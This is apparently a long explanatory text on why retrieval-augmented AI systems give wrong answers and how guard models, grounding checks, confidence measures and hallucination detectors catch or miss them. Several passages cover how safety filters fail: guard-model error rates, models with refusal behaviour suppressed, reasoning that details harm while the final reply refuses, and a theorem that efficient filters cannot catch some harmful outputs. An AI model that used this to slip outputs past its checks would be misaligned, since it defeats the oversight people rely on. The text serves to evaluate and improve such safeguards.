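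Part of PFaithBench measures how often models fail to follow the text they are given. It pairs each of 791 questions with an original passage and an altered one that contradicts real-world knowledge. Gemma 4 31B gave the passage's answer for 85.5% of the originals but only 42.1% of the altered versions. It declined to answer for another 13.3% of the altered versions, and for the remaining 45% or so it gave an answer that did not match the text. Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning on dropped from 89.6% on the originals to 54.2% on the altered versions.

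Whether a model should follow a retrieved document over what it learned in training depends on which is right. Ju and colleagues took a passage about the Virgin Mary's reported appearance at Lourdes in 1858 and replaced Bernadette Soubirous with "Kiyomori". A model that follows the altered passage will answer "Kiyomori", so it has to contradict the passage to give the correct answer, "Bernadette". They made 99,094 such examples to train models to follow the supplied text. A model that always did so would handle new policy terms well but would also repeat every mistake in them.

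Researchers also disagree about what a model should do when it learned the answer in training but the retrieved documents don't contain it. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, want it to ignore the documents and answer from memory. If neither source has the answer, they want it to decline, and they count even a correct guess as wrong. Zhang and colleagues want it to decline whenever the text is insufficient, regardless of what it learned in training. The better rule depends on the job. A general study assistant would be needlessly unhelpful if it refused to name the capital of France because a search had failed. The insurer should use the stricter rule, since anything the model learned in training about the insurer's policies may be out of date.

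Shin and colleagues' rule is also harder to apply in a live system. They test whether a model can answer a question correctly without documents by asking it several times and comparing its replies with the correct answer. A live system doesn't have the correct answer, so it must estimate whether the model would be right without documents.

### How an early error spreads through an agent's searches

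An agent that searches repeatedly has more chances to find the right document, and more chances to go wrong. Mishra and colleagues describe its working memory as a growing collection. Let M_t be its contents at step t. A search adds passages to it, and a reasoning step adds a conclusion:

M_(t+1) = M_t ∪ {retrieved passages}, or M_(t+1) = M_t ∪ {conclusion}

The agent chooses its next action based on everything in M_t, so a mistaken conclusion can influence the next search just as a document can.

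Suppose a customer has a policy called Globe Plus, which the insurer has renamed TG-240. The agent finds the notice listing the new names, but reads the wrong line and records TG-204. It then searches for TG-204, finds the current terms and accurately reports the excess. The answer agrees with a genuine, up-to-date document for the wrong plan, so a check that compares the answer only with that document will pass it.

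If each of five steps is correct 95% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, 77% of runs end correctly (0.95⁵). That calculation is pessimistic, because an agent can spot inconsistencies. For example, the TG-204 terms might give 2024 as the plan's start date, when the customer bought hers in 2022. But the agent will recover only if it rechecks the notice instead of treating its earlier conclusion as settled.

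### A test of commercial legal research tools

Vendors of legal research tools have made strong claims for retrieval. An executive of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said in February 2024 that retrieval in its research tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They registered their study in advance, wrote more than 200 legal questions, ran them through three commercial tools and GPT-4, and checked the responses by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted it as incomplete if it refused to answer, did not address the question or gave correct facts without a source.

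| Tool, as of 2024 | Accurate | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 17% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | – | 43% | – |

The figures for Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, come from Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, which covers the first version of the study, and from Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the researchers' own summary. The last column leaves out incomplete responses. This greatly changes the figure for Ask Practical Law AI, which gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the questions. It hallucinated on about as many questions as Lexis+ AI, but its full answers were more than twice as likely to contain a hallucination.

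Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. An answer based on *Casey* can be faithful to a real judgment and still misstate current law, much like an answer based on the insurer's 2024 terms. Magesh and colleagues point out that similar wording is weak evidence that a legal text applies, since that depends on the place, the date and any special conditions. A model may also follow a general rule that was common in its training text even when the retrieved document contains an exception. Attaching a real reference to a wrong claim may make readers trust the claim more.

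Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study used Ask Practical Law AI to research statutes and case law, which is not its purpose, and that Westlaw's tool was the right one. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that, according to the researchers, the company had refused to give them access to that tool. They later added it to the study, and it hallucinated more often than either of the other tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reports that the company then replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it".

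The two figures, 90% and 42%, need not conflict. Magesh and colleagues designed their questions to expose weaknesses, so everyday questions may well be easier. Many of the other 58% of responses in their study were only incomplete, not false. But the 90% comes from internal tests by a company with a product to sell. A law firm would learn more from trying the tools on a sample of its own past questions.

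Later results are more favourable, though nobody seems to have repeated the study on current versions of the same products. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a test that the evaluation company Vals AI ran on tools available in July 2025. Three specialised legal tools (Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack) were 78–81% accurate, compared with 80% for ChatGPT with web search and 69% for human lawyers. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that required surveying the law in many states. The products and questions differ from those in the Stanford study, so the results don't show how much Lexis or Westlaw has improved. They suggest that a general chatbot with search can match specialised products on some tasks, and that the tools' errors should be compared with those of the people who would otherwise do the work.

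LLRX also reports a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues with 127 law students. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as students who worked without AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analyses but introduced hallucinations. Both tools made the students much more productive, so for this kind of work the tool with retrieval saved a lot of time without a measurable increase in hallucinations.

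## What checks after generation catch and miss

A model can get an answer wrong even with the right passage in its input, so many organisations add a guardrail that checks each answer before it reaches the user. A guardrail can catch only the errors that are detectable from what it inspects.

### Four kinds of output check

**Format rules** test the form of an output with ordinary code. The travel insurer could require every answer about an excess to contain a plan code and an amount in euros, and reject any reply that contains a line from its internal discount list. If programmed correctly, these rules block every such answer that lacks a plan code. But €500 has the same form as €250, so the outdated excess for TG-204 passes. A stricter rule could accept only amounts that appear somewhere in the insurer's current terms. This would stop an invented €900, but not the €500 if another plan still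 has that excess.

**Safety classifiers**, also called guard models, are language models trained on labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. Many also name a category, such as hate speech or fraud. They help against the kinds of disallowed output that their training covered. They let through an answer that states the wrong insurance excess, because that error is not unsafe in this sense.

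**Grounding checks** compare the claims in an answer with the retrieved text. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check. A language model first splits each sentence of the answer into separate claims, keeping negations, quantities and dates. It doesn't see the source, so the source can't influence the wording. A judge model then compares each claim with short, overlapping blocks of the source, then with the whole source, because the evidence for a claim may be spread over several places. It labels each claim as entailed (the source supports it), contradicted, or baseless (the source neither supports nor contradicts it). A single contradicted or baseless claim is enough to flag the answer.

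In their example, an answer says that a free trial lasts 14 days, requires no identity verification and includes priority email support. The source confirms the first claim, contradicts the second and never mentions the third. The check flags the claim about email support even though it could be true. This check is stricter than the software in Bal and Puhan's test, which looked only for contradictions.

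Even a perfect grounding check would pass an answer of €500 if the search had returned the 2024 terms. It would also pass "Your plan covers cancellation because of illness" even if the source goes on to exclude conditions diagnosed before purchase. The source supports that sentence, and the check would miss the omitted exception because it tests only the claims an answer makes.

**Model judges** are general language models that assess an answer by following written instructions. They are the most flexible of the four, since the instructions can cover tone, company policy or completeness. A judge can catch an omission if its instructions list what the answer must contain, such as the antibiotic, the dose and the steroid in a summary of the meningitis guideline. Without such a list, it has to use the source or its own training to work out what the answer left out. It may also accept a false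 statement because it learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the answer.

| Check | What it inspects | What it can catch | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rule | Form and exact wording | Missing fields, forbidden phrases | False content in the right form |
| Safety classifier | Content, against learned categories of harm | Disallowed output in those categories | Factual errors, omissions |
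| Grounding check | Each claim, against the retrieved text | Misused documents, unsupported claims | Errors in the source, omissions |
| Model judge | Whatever its instructions cover | In principle, any failure class | Errors it shares with the first model, anything the instructions leave out |

All four usually inspect one finished answer, so they cannot show whether the model would have answered differently on another attempt. Detecting this instability requires measuring the model's uncertainty, for example by comparing repeated answers.

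### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are bad, and a check flags 90% of the bad answers (its sensitivity) and 5% of the good ones (its false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All answers | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are right, or about 27%. The reason is that good answers are so common that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the bad ones. If b is the share of answers that are bad, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then

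share of alarms that are right = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This share, called precision, falls when the underlying model improves. If only 50 of the 10,000 answers were bad, the same check would catch 45 of them and flag about 498 good answers, so only 8% of the flagged answers would be bad. The check is useful in both cases. In the first, it cuts the error rate among the answers users receive from 2% to about 0.2%, but it also withholds 490 good answers.

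Most checks other than format rules produce a score, and the organisation chooses the threshold above which an answer counts as bad. Lowering the threshold catches more bad answers but also flags more good ones. The figures below are invented but show the usual pattern:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Bad answers passed | Good answers flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
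| High | 70% | 1% | 60 | 98 | 59% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| Low | 98% | 20% | 4 | 1,960 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium stops 40 more bad answers and flags 392 more good ones, about ten false alarms for each bad answer stopped. Lowering it from medium to low stops only 16 more, with about 92 false alarms for each. A pharmacy might accept that rate for dosage answers, but it would be far too high for the insurer's questions about opening hours.

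### Error rates in recent tests

In recent tests, even the best guard models often exceeded the 5% false positive rate of this example, though the rate varied widely with the material. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 5,000 responses, in English and Chinese, from openly available models. Half of the models that wrote the responses had their refusal behaviour suppressed, which is partly why 45% of the responses were unsafe. The best guard model on these responses, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of the unsafe ones and flagged 14.8% of the safe ones.

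Other models made far less balanced errors. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard 2 flagged safe text much more often than they missed unsafe text. LlamaGuard 4 and OpenAI's GPTSafeGuard did the reverse. In one false alarm, GPTSafeGuard classed a general overview of investment products as inappropriate financial advice.

In TRACE, 83% of YuFeng-XGuard's alarms were right. If its false-positive and false-negative rates stayed the same in a service where only 2% of responses are unsafe, only 11% of its alarms would be right. These error rates are also uncertain. The labels come mostly from a majority vote of three language models, so the rates measure agreement with those models as much as accuracy.

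False alarms also vary with the subject. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, took rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains and had language models write examples that broke them. They then had each example changed as little as possible so that it complied, which makes these safe examples unusually hard to recognise. They give each of 19 guard models a recall (another word for sensitivity) and an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If half the examples in a domain are safe, as the pairing implies, the false positive rate follows from the two:

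false positive rate = 2 × recall / F1 − recall − 1

| Domain | Granite Guardian 3B: recall | False positives (estimate) | WildGuard: recall | False positives (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 86% | 4% | 77% | 1% |
| Law | 74% | 11% | 64% | 3% |
| Cybersecurity | 90% | 22% | 86% | 29% |
| Education | 84% | 27% | 65% | 23% |
| Social media (messaging) | 82% | 48% | 85% | 39% |

The estimates are rough. For one of the weakest models, the formula gives values above 100%, which suggests that some published scores are averages over several categories. Still, the differences between domains are large enough to matter. A bank could find either model usable, while a messaging service with similarly difficult content would block a large share of harmless text.

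A newer version of a guard model can be worse at some tasks. The LlamaGuard series raised its average F1 score on rules for Instagram from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, but its score for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. An organisation that upgrades its guardrail therefore needs to repeat its own tests.

Guard models usually give a probability with each verdict. Having a person review only the uncertain verdicts works only if the wrong ones come with low confidence. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence and found that even accurate guard models produce them. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was among the best at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but it made substantially more of these errors than Lek and colleagues' own guard model. In a separate test on 113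 harmless prompts that each contained two suspicious words, WildGuard raised one false alarm, with 99.4% confidence, so a reviewer who saw only uncertain verdicts would have missed it.

Guardrail models sometimes flag a safe response because the user's prompt was unsafe. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The verdicts should have stayed the same because the responses did, but with the unsafe prompts, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. Verdicts hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses.

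Developers' own figures for new checks are somewhat better, but far from perfect. Most guard models predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard, the model by Lek and colleagues, instead estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two. Its average F1 score over six datasets was 84.9%, nearly the same as WildGuard's 84.8%. Its advantages are better calibration (a closer match between confidence and accuracy) and fewer false alarms. On harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito, it flagged 12%, compared with 23% for WildGuard and 20% for the largest Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%, but scored lower overall at separating safe from unsafe text. LLaDA-Guard also needs several calculations per text, while the others need one.

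A guardrail's scores can differ widely between tests. WildGuard's F1 scores were between 84% and 95% on the three sets of responses that Lek and colleagues used, but 69.9% on the responses in TRACE.

Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART, which checks for unsupported claims, on 408 answers. They report that 84.5% of its alarms were right and that it flagged 71.8% of the answers with such claims, missing more than a quarter. Its F1 score was 0.776, against 0.424 for the best rival they tested. These scores depend heavily on the labels. When annotators reviewed the 408 answers a second time, the number of passages marked as hallucinated rose from 86 to 865. Under the old labels, correctly flagging one of the newly marked passages would have counted as a false alarm.

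### What happens after a flag

The simplest response is to block the answer. This protects the customer from the wrong excess of €500, but she still doesn't know that the correct figure is €250. If she has to decide today whether to file a claim, "I can't answer that" may be of little use. Blocking lowers the rate of false answers without adding correct ones, and each false alarm blocks a correct answer. A fair test of a guardrail should report how many questions get a correct answer as well as how many get a wrong one.

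The system can also have the model generate a new answer. This works well for unstable inference, since the next attempt may follow a better line of reasoning, but not if the cause persists. For example, a model that has only the 2024 terms in its input will probably give €500 again. Telling the model what was wrong can help, so a grounding check that names the unsupported claim is more useful here than one that only returns a score. Safety classifiers are poor at giving such reasons. In TRACE, three classifiers explained their verdicts, and even the best one's explanations overlapped very little with the evidence that annotators marked.

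Repeated attempts also give wrong answers more chances to pass the check. Suppose the model is wrong every time, the wording varies, and the check independently misses 10% of these answers. If the system keeps trying until an answer passes, up to five times, the user has a 41% chance of receiving a wrong one (1 − 0.9⁵). In practice, attempts would resemble each other, so the misses would not be independent and the figure could be higher or lower. A sensible system stops after one or two attempts and searches for better documents or hands the case to a person.

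This handover, or escalation, is the only one of the three responses that can bring in knowledge from outside the system, because an employee can look up the current terms or call the claims department. But in the example with 10,000 answers, she would receive 670 cases, of which 490 need no correction. Reviewing all 670 at three minutes each would take more than 33 hours, and she would never see the 20 bad answers that passed.

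### When the check comes too late

Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text while the model is still producing it. If a guardrail checks only the complete text, a customer may have read most of it before the check finishes. Deleting the message and adding a correction can fix a wrong opening time, but it cannot undo the disclosure of an internal discount list.

Holding back the whole answer until the check is complete avoids this but makes the user wait. A compromise is to check the text in pieces, but a piece can mean something different from the whole. For example, "Your plan covers cancellation because of illness" may be followed by an exception in the next sentence. Lek and colleagues saw a related problem when they revealed prompts to guard models in steps of 10%. Many of the models jumped from a low probability of "unsafe" to near certainty as soon as a suspicious phrase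 appeared. The experiment used prompts, not streamed answers, but it suggests that checking in pieces could cause false alarms that the rest of the text would have prevented.

Some products also show the model's intermediate reasoning before the answer. In TRACE, some of this reasoning described how to do something harmful even though the final response refused. A user could already have read the reasoning by the time a check runs on the final response. Guard models also did worse on reasoning than on final responses, with average F1 scores of 66.3% and 70.5% respectively.

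The order matters even more when the model can act. Suppose the insurer's assistant cancels the wrong policy and then writes a polite confirmation. A check on the confirmation would find nothing objectionable, and the customer would already be without cover. The check has to come before the action and inspect the policy number and the customer's request. For actions that are hard to reverse, such as a payment, it makes sense to wait for the check even if it is slow.

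### A theorem about filters

Better guard models would reduce many of these errors, but there is a theoretical limit to what filters can guarantee. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for every language model there is a second model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This is true even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They also prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

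In both results, an "efficient" filter is one whose running time grows at most like a fixed power of the size of the problem. The proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that take a set amount of computing time to solve and allow no shortcut. Cryptographers commonly assume this, but nobody has proved it. For output filters, Ball and colleagues also assume that neither the model nor the filter can consult the true measure of harm while the system is running, although both may have learned from examples beforehand.

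The theorem rules out a filter that works for every possible model and every possible kind of harm. It doesn't show that filtering is impossible for the models people use today, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct for prompt filters may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and cite the theft of over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. This is a good argument for caution where somebody is trying to get harmful text past a filter, but it is much weaker for ordinary errors, such as misreading a table of excesses, which nobody is trying to hide. The theorem does not predict how often a guardrail will miss such mistakes.

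Ball and colleagues also point out that output filters are trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognize. The insurer can compare an excess with its current terms, so the theorem is no obstacle there. The theorem is more relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to judge from the text. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude clients with certain characteristics. A grounding check could confirm every figure in such a plan and still miss the discrimination. To find it, the insurer would have to work out which customers the plan would turn away.

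## Confident errors that automatic detectors pass

The output checks described so far inspect the content of an answer. Other detectors estimate how certain the model was and flag answers with low certainty. They work to the extent that wrong answers have lower certainty than right ones, so they miss confident errors, which are wrong answers given with high certainty.

### Calibration and its measures

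A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ over bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

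Suppose the travel insurer's assistant answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, and 45 of them (75%) are correct. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 24 of them (60%) are correct. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 points in the first bin and matches it in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A low ECE doesn't mean that confidence helps to find errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the extreme case. If the assistant gave its overall accuracy, 69%, as its confidence in all 100 answers, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use that figure to pick out the 31 wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore also reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores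 1. Confidence in the original 100 answers is off by only nine points on average, but its AUROC is 0.58 if ties count as half, which is little better than a coin toss.

AUROC matters more than calibration for a detector that flags the least certain answers, but calibration matters when somebody reads the confidence score as the probability that an answer is correct. If the insurer sends out every answer at 90% confidence and expects one in ten to be wrong, one in four will be wrong.

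### Token probability, agreement and stated confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for three different quantities. Suppose a customer asks about the excess for plan TG-204, and the model begins its reply with "€500" half the time and "The excess is €500" the other half. Its token probability for the first wording is then about 50%. But if software asks the question ten times, all ten answers mean €500, so the agreement between them is 100%. When asked how confident it is, the model might answer "80%".

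Token probabilities cost nothing extra, but many commercial services don't disclose them. Measuring agreement between answers requires only their text, though ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. Stated confidence needs a single reply and works with any model, but it is itself generated text, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. Still, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites research in which the stated confidence of models trained on human preferences was more reliable than their token probabilities, which such training can distort.

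### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presents semantic entropy, the best-known detector based on agreement. The method has three steps.

First, software asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, with random sampling switched on. Second, it groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. A language model makes this judgment. Third, software computes the entropy over the groups. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

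semantic entropy = −Σ over groups of p_c × ln p_c

This is the simpler, "discrete" version, which needs only the text. The standard version weights the answers by their token probabilities and performs about equally well. If the correct excess is €250, ten answers might produce these values:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten times €250 (correct) | 0 |
| Six times €250, three times €500, once €300 | 0.90 |
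| Ten different amounts | 2.30 |
| Ten times €500 (wrong) | 0 |

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error in the case shown in the last row. With a single group, p_c is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that receives only the insurer's 2024 terms will probably say €500 every time, and that answer will score as well as a correct one.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect "confabulations", their word for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

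The method worked well within its range. Across six models from 2023 and five question sets, it averaged an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting wrong answers. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.69, and a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true scored 0.70. These tests counted every wrong answer, including those a model gave consistently, so arbitrary errors must have been common in those models.

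The software can also group answers wrongly. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The software put these answers in separate groups and raised a false alarm. Longer texts need more work, because a second biography of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each biography into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and then sample new answers to those questions.

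To estimate how many errors semantic entropy could catch, an organisation can collect its model's past errors and run each question again ten times. If most of the wrong answers stay the same, a detector that measures disagreement between answers will miss most of them.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model that has learned something false can be expected to make consistent errors, but *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) shows that models also make confident errors on questions they can normally answer. The paper classifies hallucinations by whether the model has learned the right answer and whether it gives the wrong one with high certainty.

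They tested each model's knowledge by asking every question six times, once with the most probable token at every step and five times with some randomness. They classed a question as known to the model if all six answers were correct and as unknown if none was, and left out the few cases in between. The three main models were Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all small, openly available and from 2024. For each model, the known questions made up about two thirds of TriviaQA and about a third of Natural Questions, a set drawn from Google searches.

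Simhi and colleagues then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt began with an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". With prompts that resembled ordinary use, the models got about 4–11% of the known questions wrong.

To check that the model had the knowledge, the researchers tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from their average during wrong answers and towards their average during right ones. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only where the model already has the knowledge. It corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions and 5–7% of the errors on unknown ones. This supports the distinction between known and unknown questions, although most errors in both groups remained.

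They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, data and measure, 9–43% of the hallucinations on known questions counted as certain. With error rates of 4–11%, these confident hallucinations occurred on roughly 5% of all known questions at most.

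These confident errors recur across prompts too consistently to be noise. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the sets of confident errors under two different kinds of prompt overlapped by 26–41%, compared with 5–14% for random selections from the same model's hallucinations. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found that the larger Gemma-2-27B was at least as certain of its hallucinations as the 9B version.

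Remedies that looked good on average did much worse on confident errors. Methods that decline to answer when the model seems uncertain caught many hallucinations overall but far fewer of the confident ones. This is close to true by definition, since Simhi and colleagues selected these errors for the model's high certainty. Prompts that told the model to reflect on its answer did even worse. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only slightly less effective on confident errors than on others. When the researchers trained the probe on extra examples of confident errors, it outperformed the existing methods by 1–5%, but many errors still got through. Customers of a commercial service usually can't use a probe because they have no access to the activations.

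Checking answers with a second model may be more practical. Among questions that two of the models both knew, the ones each got wrong overlapped by only 9–16%. The comparison covers all errors on known questions, so the overlap for confident errors could be higher. It also does not measure falsehoods that both models learned from the same kind of training text.

### Different detectors for different failure classes

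Tong and colleagues argue that each failure class leaves a different trace. Missing knowledge and unstable inference make answers vary, so measures of disagreement should detect them. Wrong knowledge produces steady answers, and the most direct way to expose it is to compare those answers with outside evidence. Tong and colleagues built a detector based on keyword perturbation for errors caused by the wording of the question.

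The method compares pairs of candidate answers. In the question about Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, software first neutralises each keyword in turn and measures how far the model's preference moves. Then it removes an influential keyword and repeats the process with the rest. If "Warner Bros. Records" had caused the model to answer Clapton wrongly, removing it gives the clue about the All-Stars more influence, and the preference shifts to Stewart. If the original answer was correct, removing the decisive clue usually leaves the model with no clear preference. A classifier learns this difference from answers labelled right or wrong.

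The AUROC scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In ScientistQA, the model must choose which of two scientists fits a description. The "known" subset contains only questions for which the model has the necessary facts. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Detector | ScientistQA, known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword perturbation | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
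| Internal states (best of three) | 0.730 | 0.657 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.869 |
| SelfCheckGPT (consistency of repeated answers) | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| MiniCheck (comparison with evidence) | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 |

On the known ScientistQA questions, semantic entropy did barely better than chance. Keyword perturbation did very well on these questions, where context distraction accounts for 57% of the errors. MiniCheck did better still, but it could compare answers with the scientists' full profiles. On GSM8K, where mistakes can arise over several steps of a calculation, removing one keyword revealed less. Combining perturbation with other signals raised the score there from 0.747 to 0.821.

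The failure classes don't fully explain the results in the table. Perturbation had its best result on TriviaQA, where distraction accounts for few of the errors. Semantic entropy failed on GSM8K, even though a fifth of the errors there come from unstable inference. SelfCheckGPT, which also relies on repeated answers, did well there. Part of perturbation's lead may come from its training on labelled errors, which semantic entropy doesn't use.

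Trained detectors can lose their advantage on unfamiliar material. In the *Nature* study, a classifier that read internal states performed worse on questions that differed from its training data. The perturbation detector did better on new topics. After training only on scientists, it scored 0.931 on athletes, musicians and buildings, while one of the internal-state detectors scored 0.612. But the new questions still offered two candidates to choose from, as the training questions had, and customers' questions rarely have that format.

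### A theorem about learning to detect hallucinations

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem in which a detector's success also depends on labelled errors. The theorem assumes a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. The detector is given the list but isn't given the real one. It receives the true statements one at a time, and it can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each step it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point onwards.

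Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector trained only on true statements can learn to recognize a model's false ones if and only if an algorithm could identify the real world from a list of possible worlds by seeing only true statements. Work on language learning from 1967 and 1980 had already shown that this is impossible for most such lists.

A classic counterexample shows why. Suppose every statement has the form "Plan n exists". In one possible world the insurer has infinitely many plans, and in each of the others the plans stop at some number. The model outputs "Plan n exists" for every n. While the detector receives only "Plan 1 exists", repeated, the plans may stop at 1, so it must eventually flag the model as hallucinating. Once it receives "Plan 2 exists", the plans may stop at 2, and after enough repetitions it must flag the model again. If this continues without end, every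 plan exists and the model is right, but the detector keeps flagging it.

Karbasi and colleagues give another example, in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, and say that detection is impossible there too. That seems to be a slip, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals the unknown number, which identifies the true statements. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.

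Detection becomes possible for every list when errors are labelled. The detector receives all possible statements in some order, each marked true or false, and checks whether the model would produce any of the false ones. It will eventually reach any falsehood the model would produce, and it never raises an alarm if there are none.

The result is a good argument for collecting examples of wrong answers, but it does not yet provide a working guardrail. The detector judges whether the model as a whole produces falsehoods, which today's models are already known to do sometimes, while an insurer wants to know whether a particular answer is wrong. The setting also has no prompts, no deadline and no mistakes in the labels. Karbasi and colleagues argue that such simplifications strengthen the negative result, because real conditions are harder. That is a fair point about noisy data, but a real detector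 can also look up the current terms, and it can be useful while missing some errors. The positive result, in contrast, may be too optimistic, since the detector may need a label for any conceivable statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors are enough, whether some of the labels may be wrong, and whether a detector could at least tell if the proportion of false output exceeds some limit.

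A detector can limit false alarms using only examples of correct answers. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines semantic entropy with other measures of disagreement between repeated answers, and compares the scores with those for questions that the model answers correctly. With enough such questions, the method can keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level, such as 10%, with high probability. It has no similar guarantee for missed errors. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, none of the measures would detect the error, because they all depend on differences between answers.

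### How well recent models express doubt

The detection experiments above mostly used small or old models. Larger recent models can be much better at stating their confidence, though they vary widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model was unlikely to know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

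The models were scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually estimates, whereas tests that count only right answers reward guessing. Picking one of four options at random and stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

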